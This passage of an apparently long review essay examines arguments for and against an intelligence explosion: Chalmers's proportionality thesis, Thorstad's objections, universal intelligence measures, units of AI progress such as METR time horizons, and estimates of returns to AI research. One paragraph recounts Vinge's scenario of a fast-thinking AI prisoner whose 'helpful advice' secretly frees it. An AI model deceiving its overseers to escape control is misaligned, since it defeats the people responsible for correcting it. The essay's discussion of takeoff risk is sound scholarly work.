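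If the thesis is false, improvement can level off. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However many generations follow, these gains compound to a total of only about 21 percent. The table compares this with cases in which the gains shrink more slowly.

| Each gain compared with the previous one | First four gains (percent) | Level eventually approached (human level = 1) |
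|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 90 percent as large | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 2.65 |
| 98 percent as large | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 | about 130 |
| Equally large | 10, 10, 10, 10 | no limit |

Every machine in the table can design a better machine, exactly as Good said, yet in the first row the whole process ends at a level only slightly above where it began. The 98 percent row is awkward for critics as well. There the proportionality thesis is false, but intelligence still passes 100 times the human level after about 144 generations. So it isn't enough for a critic to show that returns diminish. They have to diminish fast enough to stop the series early. (All of this assumes a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something, which is itself in dispute.)

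McDermott objected in 2012 that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition in the formal argument, which requires each machine to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink below that amount. The reply is correct, but it leaves open why such a successor should always be possible. Chalmers accepts this. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, says the success of his arguments may depend largely on it, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

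His own evidence for it is thin. He suggests that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs that make the next generation's gain well over 10 percent. For example, he says the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms of this example. First, it samples only one moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which counts against a tight link between the two. It is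 also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves, as the next step in the argument would require.

Both criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

Chalmers's fallback is that machines could become much faster and more numerous even if intelligence itself soon levels off. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and suggests that it would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog. Such a being would have many of the effects of superintelligence, which may be what matters in practice. But in 2010 he had stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so the fallback does not save the third premise as he wrote it.

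### Why the gains might shrink

In the 1998 discussion, Hanson had given a reason to expect diminishing returns, which was that engineers make the easy improvements first. People who believe in an explosion, he said, assume that a machine engineer would find each 1 percent gain in its own intelligence equally hard. Schools also teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Computers had been making chip designers more capable for decades, but chips did not improve at an accelerating rate, because the design problems were getting harder too.

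Thorstad makes the same objection with more data, as one of his five reasons for doubting that machine intelligence could grow as fast as an explosion requires. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. A unit of semiconductor research effort achieved one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems that are left.

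The semiconductor case can also be read the other way. Chips kept improving exponentially through that eighteenfold fall because companies added enough labour and capital to make up for it. Thorstad considers this unsustainable, and with human researchers it probably is. But in an intelligence explosion the machines do the research, so each improvement also adds to the research effort. The explosion depends on that effort growing faster than the problems get harder. Examples from drugs and farming can't settle whether it would, because better drugs and crops don't carry out further research.

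Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers more specific reasons to expect easy gains. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence requires. He suggests several reasons recalcitrance might be low. For example, the owners of the first simulated brain could simplify it so that it ran faster, or a system that had learned from a small collection of text could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but thinks they show only that some early improvements would come quickly. Bostrom concedes that simulated brains may soon reach diminishing returns.

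Thorstad also argues that performance grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power rose exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, while performance rose only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent if intelligence had kept pace with hardware.

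Vinge had sketched a similar possibility in his replies to the 1998 commentators. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity never happened, and proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He didn't claim this was true, but said he would bet on it if programmers went on engineering software piece by piece. He thought the singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology. Machine learning is much closer to the second approach, but the survey Thorstad cites includes systems that learn and still finds straight-line gains.

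The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because their shape depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent are multiplied by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure by which intelligence grows exponentially, but they would also have to show that the measure tracks the ability to design better machines.

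### How long a generation takes

Even a constant 10 percent gain per generation produces an explosion only if the generations are short. If each takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which barely fits "within decades". If each takes a month, they take about four years. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff extended the argument about speed to its limit in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could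 occur without any gain in intelligence, just as an intelligence explosion could occur without any gain in speed. If each doubling of speed also brought a 10 percent gain in intelligence, both would become infinite within four years.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity, but the process would break down long before reaching it. By the 49th generation, when intelligence passes 100 times the human level, the whole design cycle would have to take less than a quarter of a microsecond, which is too short to make or test a new chip.

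More made a similar point in 1998, arguing that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They would also need money and the cooperation of people and organisations that move at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected a surge of progress rather than a singularity.

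Two more of Thorstad's reasons apply here, bottlenecks and physical constraints. An algorithm can't finish before its slowest part does. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

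Another commentator raised the point that superhuman beings would depend physically on ordinary people. Vinge replied that the beings would soon have their own infrastructure. They may well, but they would have to build it using existing mines and factories.

These objections are strong against a takeoff that lasts days but much weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades. A tenfold speed-up, the most that Thorstad's example permits, would cut those 98 years to about ten. Physical limits are certain to stop the process eventually, but they undermine the third premise only if they do so before machines are far more intelligent than people. We can't tell whether they will from the width of a transistor or the end of Moore's law.

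Hanson's other objection in 1998 was that making minds smarter or faster once would raise economic output but not its later rate of growth. He accepted that larger economies might grow faster, but this effect would have been present for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect more than the usual acceleration. He is right about any single improvement, but an intelligence explosion would be a succession of them, and growth would speed up if they became larger or more frequent. This objection therefore depends on his other one, that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

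Vinge never really answered Hanson's point that the problems get harder. After Vinge softened his claim that the future would be unknowable, Hanson told the mailing list that timing was now the central issue. A reply by Finney (1998) quotes Hanson's complaint that Vinge had responded to More's doubts about speed only by pointing to his answer to Bostrom. In that answer, Vinge relied mostly on his analogy with the way people outpaced evolution, which doesn't address Hanson's point.

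In 2012 Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since cultural progress and the long rise in IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the argument's time limit. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, so three centuries at that rate would add 90 points. That might amount to AI+, but it would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

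### How much has to be true

Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks that anyone who proposes such growth must give many excellent reasons for it, and that the suggestive considerations offered fall well short.

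Thorstad is surely right to reject that model, but Chalmers's conclusion does not require anything so extreme. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. The hundredfold rise in Chalmers's illustration would take about 233 years at that rate. That is too slow to count as "soon after" or as an explosion, but it would still produce superintelligence within centuries, and someone who accepted all five of Thorstad's reasons could still expect it.

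Recent replies to Thorstad mostly defend a weaker hypothesis than the one he attacks. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a philosopher co-author, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, judging the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but it finds it credible that AI systems could quickly improve themselves enough to matter for safety.

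Readers of a draft of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned its assumption that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers doubles the amount of research they do. One objected that five copies of ChatGPT do not produce ideas five times as good, because the copies are identical, whereas each new human colleague brings different ideas and training.

Davidson's co-author answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that copied Ava would get the same talent every time, while one that hired more people would have to take weaker candidates once the best were gone. The copies could also work on different problems and learn different things. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would be nearly as good as a few more engineers, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement. If the critic is right,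 each increase in computing power produces less additional research than the last, and the feedback has to be stronger elsewhere to keep the gains from shrinking.

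## Whether intelligence is a quantity that could explode

Any calculation that assumes 10 percent gains in intelligence needs a scale to measure them on, and critics doubt that one exists. The quantity that grows might be the speed of thought, the quality of a mind, a score on some general test or a collection of separate abilities, and a rapid rise in one doesn't guarantee a rise in the others.

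### Faster minds and better minds

Even weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, could be formidable. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

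Speed helps a mind less if it lacks the necessary abilities, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed. He added that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. The rewiring would be the step towards strong superhumanity, which means a better kind of mind.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that faster chips don't by themselves produce more intelligence, just as a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not shorten. Despite his title, Walsh accepts that AI may become superhuman and doubts only that runaway growth will follow, as Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

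A dog can't play chess however fast it thinks, so the dog example is a good answer to anyone who infers better minds from faster hardware. The example has less force once a machine has reached the human level, because human engineers already design computers and much faster engineers would presumably design them sooner. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which summarises Walsh's arguments, also notes that a large difference in speed would make a machine very hard for people to control.

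In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which only computing resources shoot up, from an intelligence explosion. If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, they interact exactly as before, and only an outside clock would reveal the change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events, so it should decide better, though it receives less new information per hour of its own time. If only the environment speeds up, the agent's decisions are better informed but less considered. Hutter suspects that both kinds of gain run out, because thought can extract only so much from limited information and a limited thinker can use only so much of it.

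Extra speed adds intelligence only when the agent makes good use of the extra thinking. A chess program does, because it can search further ahead. In more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible decision, however long they run.

Hutter also asks whether, of two programs that give the same output for every input, the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers had stipulated that it isn't. In his later reply, Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then deciding which to call intelligence. But these overlap, since a better algorithm often gets the same result with less computation.

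### One score for every possible mind

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg had already proposed a definition that covers any agent, human or machine. After comparing about 70 earlier definitions, they described intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives each agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

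The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

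*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that these weights encourage agents to apply Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. It also calls the measure unsuitable for testing real agents directly, because no program can compute K for every environment and there are infinitely many environments to test.

The measure does settle Hutter's question about the two programs. Both get the same score, because the measure counts only the rewards an agent earns and the environment waits while the agent thinks. *Universal Intelligence* rejects adding resource limits to the definition, calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". The AI researcher Pei Wang disagrees, and considers coping with too little time part of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his rival definition, the capacity to adapt to an environment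 "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

No agent can score above 1 on the Legg-Hutter measure. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter devised, which makes the best possible decisions but needs infinite computation. Hutter writes that, at face value, this upper bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could play more intelligently than a perfect player, however fast computers became. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it takes far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it.

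No agent ranks above AIXI whatever scale we use, but the scale determines whether AIXI's score is 1 or infinity. Hutter shows this with chess. Suppose a program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1, perfect play, at time 1. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), it scores 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinity at time 1, though it plays the same games.

Hutter doesn't believe this rescaling creates a real explosion, because a program that gains 0.001 on the original scale is only slightly better. But he allows that a tiny advantage might decide which agents close to AIXI survive. Small differences in score may also matter because the formula gives complex environments very little weight. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^-301, so a machine could go from complete failure to perfect success there and its score would change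 only after about 300 decimal places. We can therefore infer very little from the upper bound about how much more a machine could achieve than people do in a world as complicated as ours. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top of the scale, but he can't rule it out.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

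### Many abilities instead of one

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that no single weighting of abilities is the right measure of intelligence. He thinks intelligence consists of many abilities that different minds have in different proportions, so there is no single scale that runs from mice through people to superhuman machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists a related objection from Walsh, that it is unclear how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to grow so quickly.

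Researchers disagree about what to measure as well as about the weights. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On that view, the right measure is capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power, and a very capable system that needed enormous inputs might not be very intelligent.

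This objection weakens the idea of an explosion more than it weakens the superintelligence claim. Good's ultraintelligent machine, far better than people at *all* intellectual activities, would count as more intelligent than people however we weighted the different abilities. A machine that programs better than anyone but judges a stranger's motives worse than most people is harder to rank. If each generation in an explosion gained some abilities and lost others, there might be no answer to whether intelligence had risen.

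Chalmers replies that the argument needs only two capacities, which he labels G and H, rather than general intelligence. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that people can build a system with more of it than they have and that the proportionality thesis is true of it. H can be any capacity we care about, as long as a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. For example, if G were programming ability and H were some kind of scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming ability would improve that reasoning too.

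H may rise much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, and G grew by 10 percent per generation, it would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. H need not even improve in the machines that design their successors. In one of Chalmers's examples, greater programming ability may not make a system happier, but it might help that system create happy ones.

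The reply succeeds against Kelly, because programmers can be better or worse even if minds in general can't be ranked. But it depends on the correlation between G and H. Many human cognitive abilities are correlated, and psychologists often summarise this pattern as a general factor called g. Chalmers accepts that the pattern might not hold in machines and calls the extent of the correlation an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities will correlate to make an explosion interesting.

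Ord gives a reason to expect gaps in what machines can do. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Since programming is fairly easy to check and wisdom isn't, an explosion in programming ability could leave machines below the human level at other things. They would still transform software, but the superintelligence claim would be false.

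### The problem of units

If everyone agreed on how to rank machines and people by a single ability, the ranking would be enough to say that a machine had overtaken people. But it would not show the size of the gaps between them, which Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires, because it compares the gap between the machine and the most intelligent human with the gap between that human and a mouse. The "orders of magnitude" in Thorstad's version of the hypothesis require ratios, and therefore a scale with a meaningful zero, which a ranking also lacks.

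If people score 10 on a scale and each machine designs a successor that scores 10 percent more, the 49th generation scores about 1,067, more than 100 times the human level. Replacing every score with its base-10 logarithm keeps the machines in the same order, but people now score 1 and the 49th generation scores about 3. Each generation adds the same 0.041 points, so the score grows linearly. On this scale, reaching 100 times the human level would take 2,392 generations.

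The proportionality thesis is true on the first scale and false on the second. Chalmers admits that almost any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. That excludes absurd scales, but we can hardly judge by intuition whether one physicist is 10 percent or 50 percent more intelligent than another, and the argument depends on numbers of that kind.

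Changing to a logarithmic scale can't remove a finite-time singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if one grows without bound whenever the other does. He shows that switching between similar measures never changes whether there is a singularity, though it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Hutter's two chess scales aren't similar, because one stops at 1 and the other has no limit.

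Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. A coordinate singularity comes only from the way we measure something, while an essential singularity remains however we measure it. His example of a coordinate singularity is a machine's average time between mistakes. If the machine makes a mistake once an hour, then once every ten hours, and eventually never, that average goes to infinity, but its accuracy only reaches 100 percent, which is ordinary for a simple machine.

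This agreement about infinity helps only a little with real data, which never reach infinity. Over any finite period, we can turn one steadily rising curve into any other by stretching and squeezing the vertical axis. We can therefore say definitely whether progress is accelerating only when the units are meaningful.

People also judge intelligence on a scale that compresses differences far below the human level. In Sandberg's case, which he credits to Yudkowsky, linear progress looks like the exponential e^(a+bt) on that scale. If the apparent level doubles every year, a machine seems to gain as much in the year it catches up with people as in its whole previous history. If ordinary people and geniuses are close together on the underlying scale, the machine passes the entire human range soon afterwards.

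The jump in this case exists only in people's impressions, but Sandberg adds that a machine's power to affect the world might follow the same curve. A small gain in ability could matter enormously if it were the last one needed to replace a human worker. The effects would then be sudden even if the machines improved at a constant rate.

### Two scores for the same AI models

Two widely used measures of AI progress differ in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

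GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, appear on both measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them ECI scores of 125.8 and 150, a rise of 24.2 points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives them horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold rise, or 5.9 doublings. (METR has since corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to about a quarter, which makes little difference here.)

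| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Average pace between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 points | 150 points | 10 points a year |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | One doubling every 4.9 months |

So each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 ECI points. Two models aren't enough to establish a general rule, but the later trends roughly agree with it. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show the best ECI score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At 4 points per doubling, that straight-line rise in points should produce exponential growth in minutes, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

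Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations report their results. The ECI rests on an equation for how well a model does on a benchmark:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score as a fraction of the maximum, C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. METR fits the same kind of curve to a model's chance of completing a task, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the time people take to do the task in place of D. Epoch AI reports C itself, rescaled to convenient numbers, while METR converts its logarithm back into minutes. METR's exponential would become a straight line if it published the logarithm instead, and Epoch AI could turn its straight line into an exponential by publishing e^C.

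An ECI point has no meaning outside the benchmarks and models used to calculate it. Like a chess rating point, it represents a change in the odds of success, and its size depends on the numbers Epoch AI chose to assign to its reference models. METR measures tasks in minutes of skilled work, a unit employers already understand. These times can also be compared as ratios, since a four-hour task takes a person twice as long as a two-hour one.

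The time horizon is therefore the better measure of the pace of progress, but that doesn't make it a measure of intelligence. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained computer work, and a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't twice as intelligent in any obvious sense. Ord compares the horizon to the average time between mistakes. If it went to infinity, the model could do tasks of that kind perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. He also notes that the tasks go up to only 16 hours, and that METR says its current tests can't estimate longer horizons. The ECI has kept rising past that point, reaching 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At 4 points per doubling, that would correspond to a horizon of more than 60 hours.

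Neither score directly measures the ability to design better AI, which is what an intelligence explosion requires. Ord notes that some recent models avoid this problem by tracking the computational efficiency of AI software instead of its intelligence. Efficiency has a natural unit. If software needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord points out that this kind of rapid growth would be an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

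## The growth condition for an explosion and what has been measured

Because software efficiency has a natural unit, researchers can use it to state the argument for an intelligence explosion as a testable condition. The condition compares how much research effort AI adds with how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Published estimates disagree on whether the condition is met.

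### Bostrom's ratio

An early version of the condition appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, adjusted for quality, and it can come from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort each further gain takes.

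Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the shape of growth depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the rise in optimisation power, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. Bostrom considers it highly likely that the transition would take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

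As Thorstad objects, Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance cover only the early stages of growth, while an explosion requires growth to stay rapid as intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. We can calculate a system's past recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress, but we can't use that ratio to settle whether growth would stay rapid, because it doesn't give us future recalcitrance.

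Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the same question as one about returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. A chain reaction grows only if the factor is above 1, but its speed also depends on how long each cycle takes.

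If the factor for AI is below 1, Yudkowsky expects a "fizzle", in which millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one would. He leans toward an explosion, partly because evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in the human brain. This evidence is indirect at best, because natural selection and software research may face very different obstacles.

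### The condition on r

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, the amount of AI work it does with a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the research labour that goes into improving it. Recent work mostly uses an equation that economists had already applied to other industries:

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·L^k

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^k/A^b. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve. The exponent k measures how much extra researchers add, and it falls below 1 if they mostly duplicate one another's work.

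While people do the research, L depends on hiring. A grows at a steady rate only if L^k rises as fast as A^b, so A doubles k/b times for each doubling of L. The ratio k/b is r, the returns to research. Under steady growth, cumulative research input doubles as often as L does, so r can also be measured as the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = cA, with c a constant. The growth rate becomes

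c^k·A^(k−b)

The proportional growth rate rises with A only if k is greater than b, which means r is greater than 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, with k − b in place of the exponent e from the general equation. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 1 and a first doubling time of 12 months.

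| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times as long | 1.0 month | 3.9 years |

Even at r = 0.8, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 20 years. Growth keeps slowing, but efficiency never reaches a ceiling, so evidence that r is below 1 would count against an explosion without ruling out enormous progress. The speed of growth depends on more than r. With k = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

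Progress could also jump when AI first takes over the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that this jump might be large enough to be called an "intelligence explosion" even if progress never accelerated again.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many human researchers a company's AI could match. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They reckon that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading companies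 employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models, and it includes the computers that now serve customers.

Full automation and acceleration are easily confused because both are called "recursive self-improvement". In a note published by METR (2026), two of its researchers write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for improvement without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term in the last sense, for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says the company has not reached that point. Anthropic could reach full automation even with r below 1.

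### What the estimates say about r

The history of computer chips shows that r can be high even while research productivity falls. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, so keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the effort, or just over four doublings. Twenty-one doublings of capacity for just over four doublings of effort puts r at about 5. Davidson and colleagues also give about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research.

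Progress in chips, Thorstad's best-documented case of ideas getting harder to find, therefore implies an r well above 1. It did not lead to an explosion because people, rather than the chips, were doing the research. The r for research labour alone would be lower, since chip companies also greatly increased their spending on equipment.

For AI software, the estimates are closer to 1 and much less certain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) uses historical data from three subfields of AI and measures research labour by the number of authors who had published in each. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adjusts the evidence on efficiency to include other kinds of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in efficiency with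 growth in research inputs at leading AI companies.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, several areas of AI software | none reported | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Forethought, AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, leading companies | about 1 | none reported |

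Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals lies entirely above 1. They describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize" and call for experiments.

Chan and colleagues averaged the three central estimates to get k = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which implies that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

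The starting pace is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. One estimate for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, is a threefold improvement a year, while the estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. At threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the nine doublings take about 29 months. At tenfold a year, the nine doublings take about 14 months.

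These differences also affect r. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. With the same growth in inputs, a tenfold annual improvement in efficiency would give r = 2.1. A 2.5-fold improvement, which another study found for pretraining at the largest scale, would give 0.83. Depending on which published figure is used, r can therefore imply either a slowdown or a rapid explosion.

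Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Companies increased their computing power very quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the apparent improvement in software may really be the effect of more computers, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which probably makes r too low. The assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A is also questionable when AI becomes more capable rather than cheaper. Economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in an explosion would be.

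### Too few computers for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the same machines for their experiments, most might have to wait for a turn.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace experiments, for instance by choosing or designing them better. Economists often describe this with the formula

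F = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where F is research output, E is computing power for experiments, and both inputs start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, extra labour adds less and less when E stays fixed, and output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level. The limit is 2 if ρ is −1, 4 if it is −0.5, and about 1,000 if it is −0.1. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32, which agrees with the roughly thirtyfold maximum in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. A thirtyfold speed-up would compress a year's software progress into 12 days, so a bottleneck can rule out endless acceleration and still allow an upheaval.

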